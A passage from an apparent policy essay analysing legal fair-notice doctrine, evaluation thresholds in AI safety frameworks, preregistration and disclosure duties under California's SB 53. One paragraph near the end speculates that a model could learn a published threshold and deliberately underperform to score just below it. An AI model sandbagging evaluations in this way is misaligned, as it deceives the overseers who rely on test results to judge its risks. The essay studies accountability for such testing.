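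The court also distinguished an unclear rule from a fact that is hard to prove. Suppose a law bars the release of any model that scores above 60 on a named hacking test. Evaluators might disagree about a model's true score, but it is clear what the state has to prove. A law that bars "dangerously skilled" models without defining the term leaves that unclear, and a more accurate test would not clarify it.

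### When an agency's interpretation comes as a surprise

An agency can interpret its own rule reasonably and still be unable to punish a company for breaking it. The D.C. Circuit's *General Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1995) concerned polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic chemicals once used in transformers. General Electric drained old transformers and rinsed them with solvent, which picked up PCBs. It distilled the dirty solvent, kept the clean part for reuse and burned the rest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) interpreted its regulations as requiring the company to incinerate all the dirty solvent immediately, and fined it $25,000.

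The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, accepted the EPA's interpretation as reasonable but set aside the fine and the finding of liability. It asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the agency's interpretation with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. It concluded that General Electric could not have, because the regulations didn't clearly forbid distillation, the company's own interpretation was reasonable, and different parts of the EPA had disagreed about what the text meant. The EPA could require immediate incineration from then on, but it couldn't punish General Electric for not anticipating that requirement.

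Unclear drafting therefore makes rules harder for agencies to enforce. Mintz (2016), in *Development of New EPA Regulations in an Era of Scarcity*, argued that ambiguous regulations could prevent the EPA from bringing a case or weaken its staff's position in settlement negotiations.

In the Fox case, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, had openly changed its policy after the events it wanted to punish. Its 2001 guidance on indecent material said that one of the main factors was whether a programme dwelt on the material or repeated it. The singer Cher and the television personality Nicole Richie swore in unscripted remarks at awards shows that Fox broadcast in 2002 and 2003. ABC showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds in a 2003 episode of the police drama *NYPD Blue*. In 2004, in a decision about the singer Bono, the commission announced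 that even a single swear word could be indecent. It then applied this stricter policy to the earlier broadcasts and fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, or nearly $1.24 million in total.

The Supreme Court set aside the commission's orders because neither network had fair notice when the programmes aired. The government had cited a 1960 statement in which the commission warned that televising nudity might raise a serious legal question. The court found this too isolated and ambiguous to support such a large fine. As recently as 1999, the commission had treated 30 seconds of nude buttocks as "very brief" and not indecent in the context of that broadcast.

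The government argued that Fox had suffered no unfairness because it had not been fined. The court rejected this too, because the commission could by law consider past offences when it set a later fine, and a public finding of indecency could damage Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers. The commission's promise not to hold the broadcasts against Fox was not enough, because Fox would still have depended on the commission's goodwill. An AI regulator might similarly declare that a company broke its framework but waive the penalty. If a finding like this could increase a later penalty, the company could use the court's reasoning to challenge it.

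The Supreme Court didn't decide whether the new indecency policy was constitutional, and it left the commission free to revise the policy. It said that such an abrupt change would have denied fair notice on any subject, though the problem was especially serious for rules restricting speech. A close parallel in AI would be an attorney general who announced in March that every framework must contain numerical thresholds, then sought a penalty for a framework published in January without them.

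The ruling protects companies from surprises by the government, but the public can't rely on it when a company changes or clarifies its own rules late. Critics could reasonably call it unfair that OpenAI clarified its safeguards table only when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but they couldn't invoke due process against a private company.

### How precise a general standard has to be

General Electric won because it couldn't predict how an agency would interpret a technical regulation. Companies often have to follow broader laws that don't list the measures that would satisfy them, such as the federal ban on "unfair" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied that ban to the hotel company Wyndham after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The hackers took payment details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent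 charges.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit let the FTC's case against a hotel company continue, although the FTC had not issued a regulation setting out which cybersecurity measures such a company needed. The court rejected Wyndham's argument that this made it impossible to know what the law required and that it should have the same "ascertainable certainty" that had protected General Electric.

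Criminal laws must give the most notice because the consequences of breaking them are the most severe. Civil laws can be less specific, particularly when they regulate business, because companies have good reason to study the law before they act. A civil law that regulates business gives too little notice only if it is so vague that it sets no standard at all.

The Third Circuit explained that companies need more notice when a court defers to an agency's interpretation of a law. A court that doesn't defer looks for the law's best meaning, which a company's lawyers can predict using the same methods. An agency that receives deference is harder to predict because it can choose any reasonable meaning, and technical expertise or the current president's politics may influence its choice. Wyndham had argued seven times that the FTC had no interpretation that deserved deference. The court accepted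 this, interpreted the law itself, and held that Wyndham needed notice only of what the law meant, not of the agency's detailed standards.

Under the law itself, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Wyndham could use this test to compare the likely harm from weak security with the cost of improving it. The Third Circuit admitted that some cases would be borderline, but it held that a company "is not entitled to such precision as would eliminate all close calls". A company has sufficient notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

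According to the FTC, Wyndham's security was clearly inadequate. The company allegedly had no firewall at critical points in its network and allowed hotels to store card details in readable text. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. The judges thought Wyndham should have realized, by the time of the second attack at the latest, that a court could find its security inadequate.

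The judges also considered nonbinding publications. In 2007 the FTC had issued a guide recommending that businesses use firewalls, strong passwords and encryption. It had also published complaints against other companies, including a payment processor with much the same weaknesses. These publications helped companies recognize that they might be liable, even though the documents didn't establish exactly what the law required. The judges found the FTC's earlier settlement orders much less useful, because the companies hadn't admitted liability and the orders mostly dealt with future conduct.

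Guidance on AI evaluations could play a similar role if a law required developers to act reasonably. But the security guide came from the agency that enforced the law, whereas much of the guidance on evaluation thresholds comes from industry groups and non-profits. A court might give that guidance less weight as a warning about what a regulator expects, though it could still be evidence of what competent developers do.

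The Third Circuit was deciding only whether to dismiss the case at an early stage, so it treated the FTC's factual claims as true and did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law. It also left open how much notice would be necessary if a court later deferred to the agency, and noted that civil laws with penalties close to criminal ones may have to be clearer. Wyndham settled in December 2015 without paying a fine.

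Later rulings have probably made Wyndham's situation more typical than General Electric's. In 2019, the Supreme Court narrowed, but kept, deference to an agency's interpretation of its own regulations, the kind at issue in General Electric's case. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended the general practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. If judges defer less often, companies will less often be able to demand ascertainable certainty. SB 53 is a civil law that courts will interpret in cases brought by the attorney general, so it looks more like the law in Wyndham's case, although a California court wouldn't have to follow the Third Circuit.

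A standard that is clear enough for a law may still be too vague for an order directed at one company. The billing manager at LabMD, a medical laboratory, had the file-sharing program LimeWire on her work computer against company policy, and it exposed a file with personal information about 9,300 people. The FTC decided that LabMD's security as a whole was unfair and ordered it to maintain a "reasonably designed" security program. A company that disobeys such an order can owe a civil penalty, which at the time was up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day a violation continued.

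According to the appendix to *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the order required LabMD to put named employees in charge of security, identify its risks, introduce and test safeguards, choose competent service providers, and adjust its security programme when circumstances changed. An outside professional would assess the programme every two years for 20 years. But many of these requirements depended on words like "reasonable" and "appropriate", which left open what LabMD had to install or change.

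In *LABMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit found the FTC's order against LabMD unenforceable. The judges imagined a later hearing at which the FTC complained that LabMD had failed to adopt some security measure. The FTC's expert would testify that every reasonable security programme needs the measure, and an equally qualified expert for LabMD would disagree. Nothing in the order would help the judge decide between them. If the judge sided with the FTC, the agency could return and demand another measure, then another, until the court was in effect managing the company.

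A narrower order would have survived. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that the FTC could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs. LabMD could have understood that command, and a judge could have checked whether it had complied.

Courts routinely judge reasonableness. When a patient sues a surgeon for negligence, a jury hears experts disagree and decides whose account of reasonable care to accept. The Eleventh Circuit itself traced the FTC's standard to negligence law. An order is different because the government issues it to a particular company after studying that company's conduct, and disobedience can lead to daily penalties. When it writes the order, the government has both the information and the opportunity to be specific. The FTC started writing more detailed security orders in the years after the ruling.

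The Eleventh Circuit assumed that LabMD had acted unfairly and did not rule on the company's separate claim that it had lacked fair notice, so it didn't reject the Wyndham ruling. The two cases suggest that a general law can require reasonable conduct without technical specifications, but an order backed by penalties has to identify what the company must do or stop doing.

A safety framework falls between the two. It applies to a single company, as an order does, but the company writes it before anyone has accused it of wrongdoing. A penalty case over a vague promise could reach the same impasse as the imagined hearing in LabMD, though a court might be less sympathetic to a company that chose the vague words itself.

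### Publication and actual knowledge

Governments normally give notice by publishing their rules, and a published rule can bind people who never read it. In a 1947 case about an insurance payment rather than a penalty, the Supreme Court ruled against Idaho farmers who had lost their wheat in a drought. Local officials had assured them that federal crop insurance covered the wheat, but a regulation in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, excluded wheat reseeded on the same land. The farmers couldn't collect, even though they hadn't known about the regulation.

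Actual knowledge can also make up for a lack of publication. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a federal agency generally can't enforce a rule that it should have printed in the Federal Register but didn't, except against someone who had "actual and timely notice" of its terms. In General Electric's case, the D.C. Circuit similarly said that an agency can sometimes give adequate notice by telling a company, before taking enforcement action, what it must do. If an EPA official had warned General Electric to stop distilling its solvent and the company had continued, its defence would have been much weaker.

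Publishing a law isn't always enough notice. Los Angeles once required anyone with a felony conviction to register with the police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. Virginia Lambert was convicted after living there for years without registering. In 1957 the Supreme Court reversed her conviction because nothing suggested that she knew of the duty or probably would have known. Living in a city doesn't prompt a person to look up registration rules. Courts have kept this exception narrow, and a large AI company with a legal department would struggle to use it.

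Some laws make knowledge a condition of the penalty. The Eleventh Circuit described two examples in the law the FTC enforces. To collect a civil penalty from a company that broke one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, the agency must show that the company knew the rule prohibited the practice, or that the circumstances fairly implied this knowledge. The agency can also sue a company over a practice already condemned in a case against someone else, but then it must prove actual knowledge. The new defendant can still dispute the facts and argue that the practice was lawful.

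To have fair notice of a penalty, a company needs to know what it was doing and have reason to think it could be penalized for it. Suppose a factory sets itself an internal limit of 60 units of pollution a day and emits 70. The manager knows both numbers but has no reason to think a regulator could fine the factory for exceeding its own limit. An AI company likewise knows the evaluation threshold it set, so its fair notice objection would have to be about the threshold's legal effect.

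### Ambiguous wording and the party that wrote it

If a contract term has two reasonable meanings and a court can't settle which is right by the usual methods of interpretation, it generally chooses the meaning that is worse for the party that wrote the term. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*. California's Civil Code includes a version that applies against whichever party caused the uncertainty.

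The Supreme Court used this rule in 1995 against the brokerage firm Shearson Lehman Hutton. The firm's standard customer contract sent disputes to arbitration and chose New York law, which didn't let arbitrators award punitive damages. When arbitrators awarded two customers $400,000 in punitive damages anyway, the firm argued that the choice of New York law ruled this out. The court found the contract ambiguous at most and read any ambiguity against the firm, which had drafted it. The customers were unlikely to have realized that they might be giving up an important right by signing.

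Courts interpret ambiguous contract wording against the party that drafted it only if real doubt remains after they consider the whole text, its purpose and any evidence of what the parties meant. They are also less inclined to do so when two experienced companies negotiated the wording together. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the Supreme Court held that an employee couldn't use this rule to obtain class arbitration from an agreement that was ambiguous on the subject. The majority reasoned that the rule is a way to decide who should bear the consequences of unclear drafting, and doesn't show what the parties agreed to.

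The contract rule would favour the critics' reading of OpenAI's safeguards table only after a court had looked at the column headings, the rest of the framework and perhaps OpenAI's internal drafts. More basically, a published framework usually isn't a contract, and a state seeking a penalty is enforcing a statute. In criminal cases, and sometimes in civil cases over penalties, courts resolve serious ambiguity in favour of the defendant, whereas the contract rule would resolve it against OpenAI.

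Courts favour the defendant in those cases partly because the government wrote the unclear rule. General Electric escaped its fine for a similar reason: the EPA could have written a clearer regulation, while the company had to work with the text it was given. An AI company writes its own framework and can clarify a sentence far more easily than outsiders can guess what it meant, so it has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt. A court could still reasonably worry about an attorney general who chose between two plausible readings only after seeing which one the company had broken.

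Even a court that accepted the analogy could use the contract rule only to choose between meanings the words allow. It could read OpenAI's phrase "reasonably hardened targets" broadly enough to include an ordinary corporate network, but it couldn't read the phrase to mean a test score of 60.

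## Whether exceeding an unpublished threshold counts as a violation

A company doesn't violate its safety framework merely because a model scores above a private evaluation threshold, unless the company promised to act on the score itself. Whether it has violated the framework depends on what it did after seeing the result and what it told people about it. But the company can't use the figure's secrecy as an excuse, because a public promise to set warning levels and act on them can cover a figure that nobody outside the company has seen.

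### Four duties that a score can affect

A company's duty to add safeguards begins when a model reaches a capability threshold, and a score above the evaluation threshold is evidence that this has happened. It's often unclear whether the duty begins when the model has the dangerous ability or only when the company determines that it does. If only a determination counts, a company could avoid the safeguards indefinitely by never making one, so this reading works only if the company must also make its determinations honestly. Some promises attach a consequence directly to a score, so exceeding the score is enough to trigger it. For example, xAI said it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test.

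A company also has to follow the process it described, which might include setting levels before testing, sending results to an advisory group, or preparing a plan after an alert. Skipping a step is a violation even if the model is harmless. Companies commit to different steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites METR's finding that nine of twelve published frameworks set requirements for how often to run evaluations, and eight set conditions for halting development. A company whose framework doesn't say how often it will test can't violate that framework by testing infrequently.

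The duty to publish covers whatever the company promised or is legally required to disclose. Frameworks rarely promise to disclose evaluation thresholds, so keeping one private usually doesn't breach this duty. The company also has a duty not to mislead, which applies to everything it says, including statements about figures it didn't have to disclose.

Suppose a company's unpublished warning level on a hacking test is 60 and its model scores 70. Staff never look into the result, and the company states in its system card that the model stayed within every internal limit. Researchers later find that the model is useless in real attacks. The company had no duty to add safeguards and may have had no duty to publish the warning level, but it skipped its own review and misled readers of the system card.

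Exceeding an unpublished threshold can be a legal violation, a broken promise or both. It is a legal violation if it breaches a duty that a court or agency can enforce, as California can under SB 53 when a large developer doesn't follow its published framework. It is a broken promise if the company did less than it told the public it would, even where no law applies. A careful evaluator decides before a test which result would be worrying. A company that doesn't do this is following poor practice, but it breaks a promise only if it said it would.

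### Why it matters when a company sets the score

Suppose a company tests a model on 40 simulated break-ins and the model completes 23 of them, or 57.5 percent. If the company had set its warning level at 50 percent beforehand, or 20 break-ins, the model exceeded it by three. If the company instead waited for the results and then chose 60 percent, or 24 break-ins, the same result falls one short.

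The result can't show which level is right, or even whether the model's underlying success rate is above either of them. If the 40 tasks are like a random sample from a much larger set, the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range containing the underlying rate, runs from about 42 to 71 percent. A model with an underlying rate of 50 percent would complete 23 or more tasks about 21 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 60 percent would complete 23 or fewer about 43 percent of the time.

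Even a company that sets its level at 50 percent in advance has to decide how to handle this uncertainty. The simplest rule is to count completed tasks, in which case 20 are enough. A cautious company might treat the level as reached whenever the upper end of the interval is above 50 percent, which takes 14 tasks. A company that wanted strong proof might wait until the lower end is above 50 percent, which takes 27. The 23 completed tasks would trigger a warning under the first two rules but not the third. If the company wrote down "50 percent" and nothing else, it could still choose among these rules after the test.

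Scientists face the same temptation when they decide how to analyse an experiment after seeing the data. Many now use preregistration, which means committing to an analysis plan before knowing the results, usually by posting it to an independent registry. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, distinguish prediction from "postdiction", which is explaining a result using data already in hand. Unlike a prediction, a postdiction isn't tested by those data, because it was made to fit them. The company that chose 50 percent in advance risked getting a warning, but a company that chooses its level after the test can always set it above the score, so we learn nothing about the model from a score below that level.

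People can do this without being dishonest. Nosek and colleagues describe hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. Researchers may misremember what a study was for, or sincerely believe they would have predicted its result. Their careers also depend on getting some results rather than others. An engineer who sees 57.5 percent a week before a planned release might honestly feel that 60 had always been the sensible level.

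Evidence from medicine suggests that the effect can be large. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that a US government institute funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Investigators in the 25 later trials had to declare that outcome in advance, and only 2 of those trials reported a benefit. Twelve of the 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related measure, so almost half might have been able to claim success if the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards.

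This comparison doesn't prove that registration caused the drop. Approvals of new heart drugs were also declining from about 1998, so later trials may have tested less promising treatments. Nosek and colleagues concede that there isn't yet enough experimental evidence that preregistration makes findings more reproducible. Medical researchers also usually hope to find an effect, whereas an AI company hopes not to find a danger, but both benefit from being free to choose how to judge their results after seeing them.

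*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference doesn't require preregistration. Similarly, an evaluation threshold can be sound without being set in advance. A company could fix its threshold at 95 percent a year before the test and still miss a dangerous model, or choose a sensible threshold afterward by careful reasoning. Timing mainly affects how much outsiders should trust the company's claim that a model stayed below its threshold.

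According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, preregistration involves specifying the plan beforehand, posting it where others can find it before the outcomes are known, and reporting all the planned analyses. A company that sets a threshold in advance but keeps it private has done only the first of these. This helps protect the company from hindsight bias but gives outsiders little to check. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls full preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

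### The case against finding a violation

A company that privately chose a level of 50 percent never told the public that it would act at that level, so it broke no promise by failing to act, just as someone who privately resolves to run five miles a day breaks no promise by stopping after three. This objection is stronger when a state wants to impose a penalty, because the principle of fair notice requires that the company not only knew the figure but also had reason to think that exceeding it could be unlawful.

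A score is also only a proxy for the ability that worries the company, and it can depend heavily on how the evaluator runs the test. Gringras gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and found that the format alone changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. One model scored 90 percent on a test of bias and 99 percent after he removed the answer options. He tested for problems such as bias and flattery, and scored the two formats by different methods, so the figures don't transfer directly to hacking tests. But a shift of 8 points would bring 57.5 percent below 50, and it would be strange if the format of the questions determined whether a company had committed a violation.

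The most practical objection is that penalties would discourage caution. Imagine two companies whose models each complete 23 of the 40 tasks. One company set its threshold at 40 percent because it wanted an early warning, and the other chose 70 percent. If exceeding the threshold is a violation, only the more careful company has committed one, and next year it will probably choose 70 percent too. Such differences are likely because, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. Ayobami (2025) also warns in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that two similar models could fall on opposite sides of different companies' thresholds. He takes this as a reason for governments to set common ones.

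Companies sometimes take precautions on weak evidence, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. This practice is worth protecting. A company would have less reason to act on its own warnings if each one could later serve as proof of a violation.

### The case for finding a violation

If a company publicly promises to act when evaluation results reach levels it set in advance, it has to act at the levels in its own records, even if it never published them. Similarly, a shopkeeper who agrees to pay a supplier whatever the shop's ledger shows as owing can't refuse to pay because the supplier has never seen the ledger.

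It's also odd for the company to complain that it had no warning, because it chose the figure, knew it before the test, and could have published it. The people who might suffer from a cyberattack could not know the figure or object to it. One purpose of notice is to let people plan, and only the company could plan around this threshold.

If unpublished thresholds never counted, companies could also reduce their obligations by publishing less, and the most secretive company would be the hardest to criticize. That company would still have to respect the capability threshold it published in words, and it still couldn't mislead people. But phrases like "reasonably hardened targets" leave much open to interpretation, and an unpublished level that the company set before it had a model to defend may be the best evidence of what it thought they meant.

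The objections show that receiving a warning shouldn't count as a violation, which is mostly compatible with the other side's arguments that ignoring one can. The company with the 40 percent level would not be in violation as long as it investigated properly. Its caution would still put it at some disadvantage, because a lower level produces more alarms and more opportunities to mishandle one. That disadvantage should be small if the required response to an alarm is modest, such as a written review before release.

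People may still disagree because they expect different things from a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes between helping companies learn how to manage risk and letting outsiders hold them to account, and finds that current frameworks are better suited to learning. If a framework is a learning tool, a score above the threshold is a useful finding, and revising the threshold may be sensible. But a company can't easily make this defense if it also relies on the framework to show regulators that it complies with the law.

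### A public capability threshold with a private score

This is the most common arrangement, and exceeding the private score isn't a violation in itself. Suppose the company in the example set its level at 50 percent in advance. It reviews the 23 completed tasks, finds that the simulated networks lacked defences that real ones have, and records why it believes the model is below the capability threshold. It has done what it promised. If it never does the review its framework describes, it has broken its promise, and if SB 53 applies to that framework, it has probably broken the law as well.

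The question is harder when a company reviews the score carefully but reaches the wrong conclusion. If its duty to add safeguards depends on its own determination that the model has a certain capability, as it does under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an honest and reasonable mistake isn't a violation. If the framework promises safeguards for any model that has the capability, the company has broken its promise even though it was careful. The private score matters as evidence in both cases, because a company that released a model after a worrying result needs a better explanation than one whose test results were all reassuring.

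A private threshold can also bind a company more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Anthropic's list of specific abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it would strengthen its protections for the abilities on the list, but it shared the list only with selected organizations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. If a model had shown one of these abilities and Anthropic had not strengthened its protections, the company would have broken a public promise, even though the public couldn't read its exact terms. The organizations that had the list could have pointed this out.

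### A score set before the test and disclosed afterwards

A company that discloses its threshold late breaks a duty to publish only if it had promised, or was legally required, to disclose it earlier. Suppose the system card says that the company set a threshold of 50 percent before the test and that the model scored 57.5 percent, and explains why the company released the model anyway. Critics may find the explanation weak, and they have the information they need to dispute it, but the company hasn't violated anything if it followed its own process.

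Readers still have to take the company's word for when it set the threshold. *Campbell’s Law Explains the Replication Crisis* warns that some scientists will dishonestly preregister their plans after they know the results, and will easily conceal it. A company that keeps its plans internal could choose a threshold after seeing its results and claim it came first, with even less risk. A false claim about the timing would mislead the public, and for a large developer in California it would probably also break the law.

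*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its criteria include whether a report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, whether it gives the conditions that would have shown its conclusions to be wrong, and whether the company preregistered those conditions. A company that omits this information hasn't broken a promise unless it adopted the standard, but readers have good reason to give its conclusions less weight.

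A company can also mislead people by choosing which thresholds to disclose. Suppose it set thresholds for five tests, its model exceeded one, and it publishes only the other four. Every figure it gives is true, but readers will get a false impression of the results. Scientists omit results in a similar way even when they have preregistered their studies. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample in which 70 percent of published papers failed to report at least one outcome variable, and researchers were much more likely to omit null effects than consistently significant ones. Publishing four of the five thresholds is poor practice if the company promised nothing more, but if it also says the model stayed below its thresholds, that statement is misleading.

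### A score that critics choose afterwards

Exceeding a threshold that critics chose after the test doesn't violate any duty. If the company never set a threshold, critics might look at the 23 completed tasks and say that anything above half is obviously dangerous. But they would be choosing 50 percent in hindsight, just as the company would be if it chose 60 percent after the test.

Critics have a better argument if they use a standard that existed before the result was known. This could be the threshold the company published for its previous model, a competitor's threshold, or the score of human experts on the same test. These figures don't bind the company, but critics can't have set them to fit the result.

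Critics can also rely on the published wording of the capability threshold, as the specialists who spoke to Nolan in July 2026 did when they applied OpenAI's definition of Critical to the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had published the definition more than a year earlier, so nobody could accuse them of inventing a standard. But the definition was vague, and as Nosek and colleagues point out, people can rationalize many different outcomes as supporting a vague prediction. The company can exploit the vagueness as easily as its critics can, so an accusation based on the wording has to connect what the model did to each part of the definition rather than rely on one striking incident.

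Failing to set a threshold may itself be a violation. If a company promised in its framework to set thresholds in advance and then ran the test without one, it failed to follow its process, whatever the model scored. If it made no such promise, running the test without a threshold is only poor practice. OpenAI's lack of a threshold for long-range autonomy in February 2026 was probably only poor practice, since the company had not clearly promised to set one.

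### A score raised or a test replaced after the result

A company that had a 50 percent level on file, saw the model score 57.5 percent and then moved the level to 60 would be in the most trouble. If it promised in its framework to set levels before testing, it has broken that promise by choosing the new level after seeing the result. If it then reports that the model scored below its warning level without mentioning the change, it has also misled the public. For a large developer under SB 53, both are likely to be legal violations.

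Research on AI ethics and on medicine supports being suspicious of thresholds changed after the results are known. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which proposes tests that a system must pass before deployment, warns that adjusting thresholds after seeing the outcomes introduces selection bias. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that trials whose investigators had changed the main outcome differed from other trials in how likely they were to report a statistically significant result. This association doesn't show why any particular investigator made a change, and a company may also have a legitimate reason for changing a threshold.

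Replacing a test can have a larger effect than raising a score, and outsiders are less likely to notice it. Suppose a company has five hacking tests, each with a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the company runs all five and relies on the most reassuring result, instead of committing to one test, its chance of missing a dangerous model rises from 20 percent to about 67 percent, assuming that the tests fail independently. Real tests tend to share weaknesses, so the true increase would probably be smaller.

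Sometimes a company should replace a test. Gringras preregistered a set of questions that he thought measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He later realized that the questions didn't test a safety property. He added a different sycophancy test in an addendum, kept the original questions as a comparison, and reported what had happened. A company with a faulty hacking test could similarly report the result against the original threshold, explain the fault, and give the new test's result. Nosek and colleagues argue that a plan with openly reported deviations still gives readers much more confidence than no plan.

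A company can also decide beforehand what it will do if a test turns out to be faulty. For instance, it could plan to drop any task whose solution was in the model's training data and apply the same 50 percent threshold to the rest. If it later finds four such tasks, and the model completed all four, the score becomes 19 out of 36, or about 53 percent. The model still exceeds the threshold, and the staff don't have to choose a rule while a release is waiting.

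An openly reported change with a good reason is therefore not a violation, unless the company promised not to make changes. Outsiders should be more suspicious of a change that turns a warning into a pass than of one that makes the company look worse, but they can judge a change only if they know about it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* could criticize Google DeepMind for making a capability threshold less precise because both versions were public. The older version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, and the newer one referred only to "historical rates".

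### A promise to set or report a threshold that the company doesn't keep

If a company promised to set or report a threshold and didn't, it has broken its promise regardless of the model's score. The company can hardly complain that it lacked notice, because it wrote and published the promise itself.

Ayobami gives an example involving a broader reporting promise. Google had committed to reporting its models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but in 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Google's name for a system card. It published test results for the model later. The commitment Ayobami quotes doesn't set a deadline, so Google could argue that it was late rather than in breach. Still, people who used the model at launch didn't have the information. In 2025 this was at most a broken promise, but a large developer that released a new model without the required report now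 would violate SB 53.

A company can avoid this kind of violation by promising less. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI committed in its February 2025 framework to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but in the August version it wrote only "we may notify", so it wouldn't break that commitment by not notifying them. OpenAI has a similar defence for some of the risk tiers missing from its system cards, because the wording of its framework is qualified. Weakening a promise without explaining why is poor practice, and under SB 53 it can also be a legal violation.

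Outsiders can usually tell when a promised report is missing, but they can't tell whether a company set a threshold that it was allowed to keep private, because a company that set none could publish the same scores. An investigator would have to ask for a record of each threshold and the date the company set it. If the company promised to set thresholds in advance and can't produce such a record, it has probably broken its promise.

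## What companies should disclose about thresholds, to whom and when

A company can keep a dated record of every threshold without publishing all of it. Some parts of an evaluation, such as the steps of a working cyberattack, should stay secret, but the score that the company treats as a warning rarely needs to be secret, at least after the test.

### Which reasons for secrecy apply to the score

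The best reason for secrecy is that a test can contain dangerous information. A biology evaluation may include questions about fixing a failed step in growing a pathogen, along with the right answers, and a hacking evaluation may include working exploits. Publishing this material would help attackers, but a threshold score such as 60 would be of no use to them. OpenAI published its threshold of 36.4 percent for a biology test in February 2026. A threshold is harder to publish safely when it is a list of abilities, like the one Anthropic shared only with selected organizations, because the list could reveal which skills matter most for building a weapon.

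Companies also hide tests so that models don't learn the answers from their training data. This justifies withholding the tasks, but it's a weaker reason to withhold the threshold, because the developer already knows that figure and could train towards it anyway. Publishing the threshold might still change how staff behave. If everyone will see that the warning level is 60, a team that gets 58 has more reason to stop there instead of trying harder to draw out what the model can do. Mowshowitz raised a similar worry about an early version of OpenAI's framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*: a company that treats safety requirements as boxes to tick can easily satisfy them and make them worthless.

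A model might also learn a published threshold from its training data. If it then underperformed on purpose, it could score just below the threshold, which would look less suspicious than a very low score. This is speculative, but it gives a company some reason to keep the threshold private until it has finished testing. After that the reason no longer applies, unless the company plans to reuse the threshold for its next model.

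Trade secrets are a weaker justification for withholding a threshold. A warning level that the company sets before testing reveals no result, and competitors can test the model themselves once it's public. The concern applies more to tests, which may take experts months to build and which a competitor could copy, and to scores, which can show how far an unreleased model has advanced. OpenAI has already published figures more sensitive than a warning level. In November 2026 it released its perplexity measurements, which developers usually guard as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that competitors would get a clearer picture of the company's position, but wrote that this concern was "outweighed by the urgency of establishing shared safety measures", in a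 passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Tests also go out of date, which is partly why Anthropic declined to specify some thresholds in advance. But a company that replaces its tests every few months can publish new thresholds just as often, shortly before it uses them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that policymakers be able to update the values of the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers, and to replace the measure itself if necessary.

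Companies are less likely to mention the legal risk of publishing a specific number.

A government can publish a limit without revealing how it checks compliance. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export controls have for decades included public thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The comparison with AI evaluations is imperfect, because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, but a score of 60 on an unknown test means very little. An AI company would have to describe the test well enough for readers to interpret the score.

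METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a threshold of this kind for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by solving, with 50 percent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outside security team could test for that ability without seeing the company's challenges, although two teams might disagree about which challenges qualify. METR wrote the draft as a template for companies that must meet European and Californian rules, and doesn't claim that following it would make a model safe enough.

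### Publishing a threshold before the test or with the model

Outsiders could learn about a threshold in at least five ways, which differ in how much the public can check without trusting somebody else.

| Practice | Can the public tell that the threshold came before the result? | Can the public compare it with the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish it before testing | Yes, unless the company had already run the test privately | Yes |
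| Publish it in the system card | No | Yes |
| Give it in confidence to a regulator or public testing institute | Only if the recipient says so | Only if the recipient says so |
| Have an independent auditor review it | Only by trusting the auditor | Only if the auditor or company publishes both figures |
| Publish a cryptographic commitment and reveal the threshold later | Yes, unless the company had already run the test privately | Yes, after the company reveals it |

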